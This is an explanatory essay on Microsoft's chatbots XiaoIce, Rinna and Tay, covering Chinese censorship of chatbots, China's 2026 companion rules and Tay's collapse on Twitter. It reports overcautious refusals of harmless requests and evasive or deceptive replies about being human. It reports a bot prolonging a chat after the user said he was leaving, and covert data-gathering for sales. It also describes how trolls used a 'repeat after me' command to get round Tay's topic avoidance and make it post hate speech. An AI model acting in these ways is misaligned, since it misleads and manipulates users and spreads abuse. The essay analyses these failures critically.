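Both bots could also be evasive. When users asked XiaoIce about patriotism shortly before it disappeared from QQ, it replied, "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest," according to Reason (2017). A test version of BabyQ on Turing Robot's site said it did not yet know whether Taiwan was part of China.

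XiaoIce remained available on WeChat, which Tencent also owned. When Business Insider asked it there whether it was patriotic, it answered "$_$!" Tencent's statement referred to group chatbots, so XiaoIce's greater exposure in QQ groups may explain why it stayed on WeChat but not on QQ.

Tencent later banned XiaoIce from WeChat for a second time. It said in a notice that the bot had broken a rule for public accounts, but didn't say what the bot had done. Some Weibo users suspected a political motive, and one wrote, "I hope that you'll be a good person once you're out of jail." The South China Morning Post got no explanation from Tencent or Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the ban was political.

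### Interviewing the bots

The 2017 removals led to *Programmatic Dreams* (Xu, 2018), in which Yizhou Xu studied the two chatbots by talking to them. He called this approach "technographic" and treated the chatbots as informants, much as an anthropologist might treat members of a community.

Xu's method suits a system whose rules are secret, because a researcher can find out which questions a bot avoids without the company's help. But it can't show who chose those questions, or whether Tencent removed the bot because of its answers. XiaoIce also picked at random among its better candidate replies, so one evasive answer is weak evidence of a filter. A researcher would need to ask the same question many times and compare the answers with those to harmless questions.

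### After Microsoft

In July 2020, Microsoft moved XiaoIce into a separate company, with Li Di as chief executive. By 2026, the company's main app, X Eva, had closed, and its founders had reportedly left the company.

There is no good evidence that censorship or the rules on AI companions that China introduced in 2026 caused XiaoIce to fail. Reporters covering those rules named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as the companies that closed companion services. XiaoIce may also have been weaker than its enormous user counts suggested. The South China Morning Post, reporting on the second WeChat ban, described the bot as "not very popular in China". Competition could be a simpler explanation, though this is a guess. By the mid-2020s, people could create their own companions in general-purpose assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

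### Political questions for newer models

Doubao and Qwen use large language models to generate every reply, so developers can't vet the answers in advance. The Chinese government has nevertheless applied its existing approach to them. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

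Pan and Xu measured how such models handle politics by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States. They took their topics from events that Chinese social media had censored, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They classed 30 of the topics as less sensitive. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations, which largely keeps chance replies from distorting the results.

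BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the questions Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, and some were badly wrong. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than deliberate censorship of the models. If training on censored Chinese text alone explained the results, the Chinese models should have been much more open in English. They were only somewhat more open, and the gap between Chinese and American models was far larger than the gap between languages. If the Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but they refused those much less often.

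This is good evidence that companies restrict political answers deliberately, although Pan and Xu say they haven't proved that regulation is the cause. Their before-and-after comparison is weaker. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules, refused least, but it was also developed at a university, which may have mattered as much as the date.

The study has other limits. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, according to their supporting information, and the newest models they tested date from 2025, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. They also sent the questions directly to the models rather than through the apps people use. In manual tests, they found Ernie Bot's app sometimes suggested a change of subject and then erased the whole conversation.

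A playful persona can make censorship harder to measure as well as to notice. Pan and Xu's measure of refusals, which counted short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", would have missed much of XiaoIce's evasion. The reply "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest" contains no such phrase, although their separate check for inaccurate answers might have caught it.

Like earlier chatbots, the newer models refuse some harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspected the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

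Chinese state influence also reaches American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state media had entered AI training data and could influence what models wrote about China. A developer can therefore pass on some effects of censorship without filtering anything itself.

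### The rules on companions

The 2026 rules deal specifically with products like XiaoIce. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they do this.

Several of the 32 articles, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, concern things that XiaoIce used to do:

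| Earlier practice | Rule since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| XiaoIce told a new user who asked if it was human, "you'll know it after chatting with me more" | Providers must make clear that the user is talking to an AI |
| It drew a salesman back into conversation after he had said he was going to bed | Providers must stop the service when a user asks to leave, and must not prolong the conversation to prevent it |
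| Microsoft reused conversations as material for later replies | Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations |
| The bot itself comforted a man who wrote that he was about to kill himself | Providers must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

The last rule could save lives, but it requires users to give up some privacy, and some people confide in a chatbot because it won't tell their family.

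The rules also forbid providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. Chinese officials had some reason for concern. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors cited by Xinhua, over a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI, though this does not mean they had given up their friends.

The same document extends political censorship to companions. A single item in Article 8 bans pornography, gambling, ethnic hatred and insults, along with inciting subversion, violating core socialist values and promoting "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own. Microsoft seems to have used the same joke to deflect both racism and talk of toppling the party. Chinese law now covers both in the same item, so providers have good reason to build one filter for everything it bans.

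The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). More seriously, the authorities can order a provider to stop the service. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments and filings. Providers must carry out an assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

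### Companies close their companions

The large companies acted before the rules took effect or on the same day. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Alibaba scheduled the closure of Qwen's humanlike characters for 10 July, and ByteDance that of Doubao's for 15 July. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explained that these features were characters for role-play and conversation rather than programs that book tickets or shop, although many reports called them "agents". TechNode (2026) reported that users had until 15 October to save their chat histories, after which the data would be unrecoverable.

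The rules did not require the companies to close companion services for adults, and they even encourage companionship for elderly people. Given the timing, compliance is the obvious motive, but Doubao told users only that it was making a "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Both motives could well have applied, since checking ages, detecting crises and moderating millions of user-written characters would be a lot of work for a side feature.

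*‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) reported that some users deleted the apps in protest, while others tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other services. Some Chinese people suspected that the government wanted women to spend less time with chatbots and have more children, but they had no direct evidence.

ByteDance stayed in the business and directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, one devoted entirely to AI characters and stories. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told Fu that it wasn't the same.

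## Rinna in Japan: abuse that stayed in private chats

Tencent blocked XiaoIce from WeChat within days of the bot's launch, but in Japan Microsoft had a partnership with the messaging service LINE, where it released Rinna on 31 July 2015. Rinna's setup page carried the Microsoft logo, and its first message to each user named Microsoft Japan as its operator. But when The Japan Times asked about the bot, Microsoft said it couldn't comment because it hadn't announced anything.

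One early user wrote, "With this, I'm not lonely any more." A 19-year-old told the newspaper he felt that he and Rinna would be friends "until the end", though he didn't think of it as a girlfriend. He especially liked that it used slang only some people would know.

Rinna had more than 1.26 million "friends" on LINE after a month and 2.119 million by the end of the year, according to Wu and colleagues, who built it at Microsoft Japan. The developers estimated that about 40% of users were female, although The Japan Times wrote of lovestruck young men. They used a machine-learning program to infer this from the conversations, because LINE gave them no information about its users. Rinna's conversation-turns per session (CPS) averaged about 19, the same as Microsoft's figure for XiaoIce in August 2015.

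### How Rinna picked a reply

Wu and colleagues described the early Rinna in a four-page paper in March 2016, the month of Tay's launch. A message from LINE joined a queue, and a central program passed it to components for text, sound or pictures. Their answers went back through a second queue. A temporary store kept the answers in order, which mattered because Rinna could send two in a row. If a user asked whether it had eaten breakfast, it could reply that it had eaten some bread, then ask in a second message whether the user was still starving.

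For ordinary talk, Rinna used both retrieval and the generator modelled on machine translation. The generator learned which phrases in a reply tend to go with particular phrases in a message. Wu and colleagues did not report how often Rinna used each method.

The program that ranked the stored replies combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It took into account the length of a reply and the probability that the reply was a "translation" of the message, or that the message was a "translation" of the reply. It also compared the message and the reply as vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network produced some of these vectors by processing each sentence forward and backward. The developers chose this method because Japanese verbs come at the end of the sentence.

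If q is the vector for a message and r the vector for a reply, their similarity is

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each message in training, the network received a reply r⁺ that someone had really given and a wrong reply r⁻. It then adjusted its weights to make

cos(q, r⁺) − cos(q, r⁻)

as large as possible. Suppose the message is "I'm hungry". If "Let's get ramen" scores 0.7 and "My train is late" scores 0.2, the difference is 0.5, and training tries to widen it. The team had no collection of wrong replies, so it borrowed replies to other messages that had no words in common.

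As with XiaoIce's ranking program, this training did not penalise offensive replies. Wu and colleagues mentioned no filter for them, though they may have had one and left it out of their four-page paper.

### Advice about love

Rinna also offered games and small services. It could act as an alarm clock, guess a dog's breed, count sheep or pretend to be a detective. Around Christmas 2015, people used its love-advice feature hundreds of thousands of times a day.

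Rinna asked users several questions about the person they loved, such as whether that person laughed at whatever they said. It used the answers to estimate how much the person liked the user, and then gave advice. Users could answer in their own words, so the program had to work out whether each answer meant yes or no. A classifier first scored the answer from 0 for no to 1 for yes. It took the question into account because some answers, such as "they laugh", mean yes only in reply to a question about laughing. If the score was close to 0.5, the program ran the answer through a general sentiment model.

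To test the feature, the developers had people check how the program had read 200 answers chosen at random from 100,000. It had read 178 of them (89%) correctly, though with a sample of that size the true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. At 89%, if the errors were independent, the program would read all of a user's answers to five questions correctly only about 56% of the time. One misread answer might not change the advice much. The developers tested only the reading of answers and reported nothing on whether Rinna was right about anyone's chances.

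### "Die", in two spellings

Rinna's users were not all so trusting. Wu and colleagues published a list of the 30 phrases that users typed most often, with each phrase's frequency as a percentage of the commonest one, *un*, a casual "yeah". These are some of the entries:

| Phrase | Frequency relative to "yeah" |
|---|---|
| "Yeah" | 100% |
| "Huh?" | 62.6% |
| "Rinna" | 47.3% |
| "Die", spelled phonetically | 37.4% |
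| "Die", written with a Chinese character | 18.4% |
| Two crude words for genitals | 13.5% and 12.0% |
| "Gross" | 11.9% |
| "Sorry" | 11.0% |
| "Like" or "love", in two spellings | 10.7% and 10.3% |

Together, the two spellings of "die" come to 55.8%, which would put the word third on the list. Users typed it more than two and a half times as often as the word for liking something, whose two spellings come to 21%.

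Rinna was therefore already receiving plenty of hostile messages before Tay existed, so it is hard to argue that Rinna stayed out of trouble because Japanese users were too polite to bait a chatbot. Many users were friendly. When the developers had a program classify users' attitudes to Rinna, positive users outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. But if that ratio had held for all 2.119 million friends, with nobody neutral, more than half a million people would have been negative. The real number was probably much smaller, since some users must have been neutral and many people add an account and forget it.

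The phrase list has no totals, so it can't show whether many people typed "die" occasionally or a few typed it repeatedly. It is also unclear whether the developers counted whole messages or words within longer ones. Whole messages seem more likely, because the particle *wa*, one of the most common words in written Japanese, would otherwise be near the top, and it stands at only 17%. If they counted words within messages, the count for the phonetic spelling of "die" would also include a harmless sentence ending that is spelled the same way.

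Some entries may be moves in a game. "Apple" is on the list at 12.8%, probably because *ringo* ("apple") is the traditional first word in *shiritori*, a word-chain game that Rinna offered. Teenagers may have played the obscenities in the game too.

Word counts also don't show tone. "Die" can be a real insult, a joke between friends, a test of what the bot will do or an expression of exasperation. Some users may well have been exasperated, since "huh?" was the second most common phrase and the most common question, which suggests that Rinna often baffled people. Wu and colleagues seem to have read the insults as exasperation. They noted how often users typed "die" and concluded that their next challenge was to improve user satisfaction. They did not discuss the abuse as a safety problem.

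They published nothing comparable about Rinna's replies, so outsiders can't tell how often it answered an insult with another. Any such replies on LINE stayed within the chat.

The insults probably did not reach other users through Rinna's store of replies either. According to Wu and colleagues, everything Rinna said came from public web pages, by way of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If Rinna had no other source, a user could type "die" a thousand times without adding anything to what it told the next person. XiaoIce, by contrast, was already reusing its conversations by January 2016. Microsoft did keep logs of what people said to Rinna, so it had material for learning from users, even if it had not yet used it. Ken Sano, a business development manager at the company, told The Japan Times in 2015 that nothing in the logs could be tied to a particular person.

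### Rinna on Twitter

Rinna joined Twitter at the end of 2015 and soon had 30,000 followers, a small audience compared with the one on LINE. It answered strangers publicly on Twitter, and some of its answers were bad.

Kotaku's *Meanwhile in Japan, Microsoft's A.I. Chatbot Has Become an Otaku* translated several exchanges from March 2016. Rinna had been chatting excitedly about anime, but after news of Tay's offensive tweets reached Japan, people began asking it about Hitler. A few times it answered with something about green onions, but when a user told it to praise Hitler, it replied "I love [him]." When asked whether he was a relative, it said it seemed so and added the Japanese equivalent of "lol". It also agreed with users who asked whether it respected Hitler or thought he was a god.

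But when somebody asked whether it hated Hitler, Rinna answered, "I hate Hitler as well." It seems to have been agreeing with whatever the user had just suggested, which a retrieval program could easily do. Its stored conversations would have included many in which one person praised a singer and another agreed, and a ranker trained on relevance might pick "I love him" whoever "him" was. This is only a guess, since Microsoft didn't publish an explanation of these particular replies.

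There is no sign that many users organised to make Rinna say offensive things. The questions about Hitler that Kotaku found were all from the previous 24 hours, which looks more like curiosity after the news about Tay than a coordinated attack. Rinna may also have lacked a command to make it repeat a user's exact words, which trolls had exploited in Tay. Wu and colleagues listed many of Rinna's features, but no such command.

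Rinna nevertheless kept its good reputation. SoraNews24 compared it with Tay, called Rinna "civil" and quoted its tweets, including one from 23 March that said its dream for the future was to wipe out all Japanese cedar pollen. But that tweet was Rinna's own post, while Tay had become notorious largely for what it said to people who provoked it. Many Japanese users also openly wondered whether a human was behind Rinna's account. If an employee did write the hay-fever jokes, they are weak evidence of how the program behaved.

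SoraNews24 and Kotaku both attributed Rinna's apparent love of anime to the people it talked to. It could just as well have come from the web pages in its data store, since the Japanese internet has many anime fans.

Rinna, one of Microsoft's successes in Asia, did praise Hitler in public, but only in a few replies. The experiment continued, and in October 2016 Rinna was still on Twitter and about to appear on television.

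### The "depressed" blog

On Monday 3 October 2016, Fuji TV launched a blog to promote Rinna's "actress debut" in an episode of the long-running drama series *Yo nimo Kimyō na Monogatari* (*Tales of the Unusual*), due to air that Saturday. In the cheerful early posts, Rinna wrote that it had got everything right on the first take and might become a "super actress".

By Wednesday, Rinna was writing on the blog that the earlier story "was all a lie", that it had failed repeatedly during filming and that nobody, including its friends on LINE and Twitter, had helped. It also wrote "I hate everyone" and said that it wanted to disappear.

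Some of the English-language press reported this as a breakdown. Brown, in *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed*, placed it alongside Tay's failure and Rinna's answers about Hitler, but acknowledged that it could be a marketing trick. Resonate's *Microsoft Japan's A.I. teenage chatbot Rinna has fallen into deep, suicidal depression* concluded, despite its headline, that the episode was most likely a publicity stunt.

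The blog's collapse was almost certainly staged. The blog belonged to the broadcaster, and the collapse came three days before the programme. Rinna's segment was called "Friends Forever", while the blog ended with Rinna saying that it did not have "even a single real friend". Sherman (2016), in *Microsoft Japan's AI Girl Rinna Appears in Live-Action TV Special*, hinted that readers who scrolled down the blog's main page might find "a few surprises". The page itself also changed, which a fault in the chatbot would not explain. NTU's *Interactive Sharing*, a student's post recommending the blog, described disturbing sounds and images and a header whose mood suddenly shifted.

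The technology also suggests that people wrote the story. The program that Wu and colleagues had described seven months earlier picked or assembled short answers to short messages. A story told over several days, with a false version followed by a confession, was well beyond its abilities. None of these reports quotes an admission from Fuji TV or Microsoft, but a small-talk program is very unlikely to have written a ghost story on its own that fit a television schedule.

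Unlike the Hitler replies, the posts were therefore not a malfunction, but they still deserve some criticism. Many of Rinna's followers were young, some had confided in it about love, and now a character they were fond of was telling them that nobody had noticed how sad it was. The people responsible presumably expected the audience to enjoy the scare.

### Coupons, quizzes and tourists

Microsoft had wanted from the start to make money from Rinna's charm. Companies already had official accounts on LINE, but Sano said users were tired of receiving adverts from them. Rinna had attracted 15 times as much traffic as Microsoft expected, and he hoped to sell the technology to companies that wanted to chat with their customers. But he acknowledged that a client would need good records of its own past conversations, and that an official account couldn't rely on people to forgive silly answers the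 way they forgave Rinna's schoolgirl character.

In Shum and colleagues' example of a grocery store, Rinna detected that a user was hungry, but instead of immediately offering a coupon for cookies, it chatted for a few more turns until it was clear what the user wanted. They wrote that Rinna turned far more people into customers than coupon sites or advertising campaigns did, but gave no figures. The result is plausible, since people are more likely to listen to a friend than to an advert. That influence also makes the practice uncomfortable, because the user had added Rinna for company and it was now promoting the shop's products.

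By September 2018, Rinna had 7 million users, mostly in big cities, and five local governments and a tourism federation had joined a project to interest them in the countryside. Microsoft's *Rinna the AI social chatbot goes out and about in Japan's countryside* describes how Miyazaki Prefecture had Rinna host quizzes with prizes, while the city of Katori used it in a multiple-choice mystery that sent players to local sights. Other places adopted a map that analysed users' comments to promote lesser-known spots. Quizzes and multiple-choice stories give a chatbot much less opportunity to say something embarrassing than open conversation does, which probably appealed to the local governments.

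That November, Microsoft demonstrated a more ambitious use of Rinna in a smartphone app. The user could put the phone in a breast pocket with the camera on, and Rinna would talk about what the camera showed. In Microsoft's example, an ordinary image-recognition program lists people, a child, a dog and a car. Rinna compliments the family, wonders aloud whether they are enjoying the weekend and warns that a car is coming. The app was still in development, and Microsoft had not set a date for general release.

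Rinna "graduated" from high school in March 2019, after more than three and a half years as a pupil.

### A company called rinna

When Microsoft moved the XiaoIce business into a separate company in July 2020, Rinna went with it. *Microsoft Spins Out Chinese Chatbot Xiaoice to Independent Operations* (2020) reported that Microsoft kept a stake and would license its technology to the new firm. Chen Zhan, who had helped develop Rinna, took charge of the Japanese side. According to Synced (2020), the move was meant to speed up local innovation and give business partners more customised services. In August, Microsoft removed Rinna from its Japanese keyboard software, where it had suggested words as people typed.

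The Japanese company rinna (spelled in lowercase) kept selling chatbot technology to businesses. In January 2022, it began a trial with Toyota and the advertising agency Dentsu at two car dealerships, according to Dentsu-ho's *Dentsu Inc. and rinna begin collaboration to provide corporate solutions* (2022). Waiting customers could chat with a scribbled cartoon bear. The company's technology handled the small talk, while a Dentsu program asked questions and interpreted the answers.

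In *A chatbot designed purely for killing time tried connecting users and companies*, Hotta explained the design on Dentsu's behalf. The bear was drawn roughly so that people would expect rough conversation and forgive replies that missed the point, as they had with the schoolgirl. It also told customers about a worry of its own before asking about theirs, because people open up more readily after someone else has. The aim was to entertain customers while "subtly gathering information" that could help to sell them things. Hotta imagined a chatbot learning that somebody drinks on Wednesdays after exercising, and then recommending a refreshing drink. Some customers may have welcomed that, but it is hard to see how they could have judged whether the exchange was worthwhile if the information was gathered subtly.

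In December 2022, rinna (2022) announced a service that let small businesses create an "AI employee" to answer customers' questions. The company was also running Chararu, a social network for AI characters. It has since moved on to large language models and released several trained on Japanese. One of its models powers Kopeln Home, a service whose characters talk aloud and remember earlier conversations, according to BabyTech.jp's *Kopel launches "Kopeln Home," an AI dialogue service implementing rinna's LLM*.

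The character has survived too, though there is little evidence of its present state. An undated entry in a startup directory, NeuronFeed's *AI Rinna*, lists it as active, with the job title "Chief AI Communicator" and, since April 2023, a second role as an AI video presenter. The entry also says Rinna has more than 8.6 million friends on LINE. If that figure is right, and Microsoft's 7 million "users" in 2018 were also friends, Rinna has gained about 1.6 million since 2018, not many more than in its first month.

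## Tay in the United States: sixteen hours on Twitter

By early 2016 Microsoft had popular chatbots in China and Japan, and it created Tay to find out whether the idea would work in the United States. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, later wrote in the company's apology that XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft wonder whether a similar program would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment".

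Microsoft meant Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, reports that it could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play Two Truths and a Lie and give "fun but honest comments" on selfies. The developers trained it partly on the banter of improvisational comedians. Its Twitter profile described it as having "zero chill", meaning no restraint, and the first reporters to try it found it rude, funny and sometimes confusing, much like a real teenager.

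### From the first tweet to the apology

Tay sent its first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!", on Wednesday 23 March 2016. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives the time as 1:14 p.m. TechCabal is a Nigerian technology site, and if it used Lagos time, the tweet went out at 8:14 a.m. in New York. Tay was also available on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, but nearly all the surviving evidence comes from Twitter, where anyone could read its replies.

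Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the next few hours on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, someone started the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy offending people. They baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but gave them little control over what it said. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/ with a working example.

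Thomas didn't give the time zone. If his times are Eastern, Tay had been running for more than eight and a half hours when the trolls found the command, and if they are Pacific, for more than eleven and a half. Either way, they had the command for less than half of the time Tay was online.

The trick also spread on 8chan, a similar forum, and on Twitter, where people saw the results and joined in. By the evening Tay had praised Hitler, called for genocide and repeated a neo-Nazi pledge. It had also called the game developer Zoe Quinn a "whore". Quinn was already a target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games.

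Shortly after midnight Eastern time, Tay signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". It had gained over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is an average of 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours.

On Thursday morning Microsoft began to delete the worst tweets. It also blocked users who had provoked them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. At the end of April, Neff and Nagy found about 93,000 tweets on the account. The difference from the earlier total suggests that Microsoft deleted roughly 3,000, or 3%, though both totals are rounded and Tay had posted some more tweets in the meantime. Some offensive tweets stayed up at first, so the 3% doesn't measure how many tweets were offensive.

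Microsoft's explanation changed over those two days. It first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these responses reflected how some people were talking to Tay. In another statement, quoted by DW, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday 25 March, Lee apologised and described an attack that exploited a vulnerability.

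### Dictated tweets

The repeat-after-me function is the best-documented source of Tay's offensive tweets. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay promised to do its best, the user typed a sentence and Tay posted it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. When the user then gave the command, Tay made the remark. Tay evidently had some way of avoiding the subject, and the command seems to have bypassed it.

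Trolls often made these tweets look spontaneous. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, they took a screenshot of only the last step to hide who had written the sentence. Microsoft then deleted many of the original tweets, which left journalists with screenshots from people who wanted to mislead them.

Ottenheimer wrote that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation "almost always" caused the objectionable ones. He gave no counts and did not explain how he sorted the tweets. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), also based on a search of Tay's tweets, attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) put the share at "some - but not all". It is safe to conclude that dictation was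 common and produced much of the worst material, but nobody has published a reliable percentage.

It is also unclear why Tay had the command. BuzzFeed News called it a game. Thomas thought developers had used it for testing and forgotten to remove it. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, an older chatbot whose conversation rules anyone can reuse, because those rules include entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

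This is closer to evidence against the theory, though Ottenheimer called it scientific proof. When Thomas typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. The rule he found online for the same phrase has the chatbot tell the user to stop playing word games. Only "repeat this" produced a copy. Microsoft could have changed the rule, but a repeat command is so easy to write that its developers had little need to borrow one.

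A second feature let users supply the offensive content. Tay could draw a circle around a face in a photo and add a caption, and people sent it pictures of Hitler. A blocklist can't catch this, because the caption may be a harmless compliment.

### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay generated other offensive replies without a user typing them out first. During an unremarkable conversation, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that it contained no command to repeat anything.

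He guessed that the program had fitted loosely related words into a sentence pattern. He suggested that if the question had been whether Gervais was a Christian, the same pattern might have produced an answer about learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Most readers would have taken that for a clumsy joke.

The Verge found that Tay had given conflicting replies about Caitlyn Jenner, an American celebrity who is transgender. Without users dictating the words, Tay called Jenner a hero and a beautiful woman in one reply and said that Jenner "isn't a real woman" in the other.

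Tay's most notorious answer was to the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, it replied "It was made up" and added an emoji of clapping hands. The article warned against treating this as a belief, since Tay had only found associations between words.

Tay could have arrived at that answer in at least three ways. Its training material included public data, which may have contained Holocaust denial. "It was made up" would also suit many questions about whether something happened, such as a celebrity rumour, so Tay might have produced it as a generic reply even if it had no information about the Holocaust. Or another user might have fed Tay the phrase earlier in the day. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Microsoft never published how Tay chose its replies.

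Tay sometimes gave offensive replies even without a determined troll. A reporter for MIT Technology Review got one with little provocation. Removing the repeat command would have prevented many of Tay's worst tweets, but Microsoft would still have had an unreliable bot on a public platform.

### Did Tay learn to be racist?

In Microsoft's apology, Lee attributed the tweets to the vulnerability. He also wrote that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people, but he was describing AI systems in general. Much of the press nevertheless reported that Twitter had taught Tay to be racist. The fact-checking site Snopes wrote in *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) that the bot had proved "beyond the shadow of a doubt" that it could learn something. The BBC reported in *Tay* that Microsoft's apology had made clear that Tay's views were a result of "nurture, not nature".

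Tay learned from abusive users in a useful sense only if their abuse changed what it told other users. Copying a sentence on command does not meet that standard.

Microsoft encouraged people to think that Tay learned from its users. It had promised that Tay would get smarter with conversation, and its first statement about the offensive replies also mentioned learning. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the words "AI", "learning" and "smarter", but still described a system designed to work users' text into its replies. Reason magazine reported that Tay drew on remarks people had taught it. XiaoIce, whose technology Microsoft used as the basis for Tay, was already reusing its conversations. It is therefore plausible that Tay reused some of what its users wrote.

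The evidence that it caused the offensive tweets is much weaker. Thomas at first wrote that Tay had stored dictated sentences and reused them in later conversations. He then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. He could search only what was still public, so he may have missed some.

Much of what Tay learned from a user may also have affected only its replies to that user. Fortune reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. *The Accountability of AI* (Liu, 2017) lists nicknames, favourite foods, postcodes and relationship status among the details it collected. If Tay learned mainly in this way, what a troll taught it would mostly have shaped its replies to that troll.

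A popular tweet claimed that Tay had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in less than 24 hours. That change isn't clear evidence of learning, because what people typed to Tay also changed during the day. Once the instructions were on 4chan, more people were typing vile things, so even a program with no memory would have produced more vile tweets. Tay also didn't settle into an opinion. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now".

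Microsoft could have provided better evidence by using Tay's logs to trace its remarks to specific users and publishing the result. Thomas quoted a similar case from an online forum, in which a programmer's chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. The programmer went through the logs and traced its hateful remarks about Asians to one especially vitriolic user.

An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay early on and called it a search engine that had nothing to do with AI. That description would fit a bot that mostly retrieved stored replies, as XiaoIce did at the time, but the commenter's identity can't be verified.

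The claim that Tay learned to be racist is unproven, and it is wrong for the tweets that users are known to have dictated. On the day itself, Quartz wrote that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned" from hateful users, and that is still the most accurate description.

### Microsoft's account

Lee wrote that the developers had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Once they were comfortable with the results, they wanted many more people to talk to it, and Twitter seemed the logical place. Then "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

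He didn't say what the vulnerability was. The repeat command is the obvious candidate, because it was a single fault anyone could exploit once they heard about it.

The claim about filtering was at least partly true. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like, although Business Insider thought it clear that the company had put none on its vocabulary. Tay also had canned answers about Eric Garner's killing.

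Sources disagree about whether Microsoft had prepared Tay for questions about Gamergate. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, said Microsoft had prepared nothing for the topic, while Thomas cited it as one with its own rule. Both could be right if Microsoft added the rule after the launch. Several users got almost the same reply, that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. In *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), The Washington Post suspected that staff had begun to edit Tay's tweets during the day. Some people protested the suspected editing under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

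The word "coordinated" is partly fair. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that pranksters, many from 4chan and 8chan, had started the offensive conversations, and the posted instructions show that they helped one another. But Reason doubted that the attack had needed any coordination, and it was right about the command, since one person could use it alone. The forums did not create the fault, but they made the abuse faster and more plentiful.

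### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

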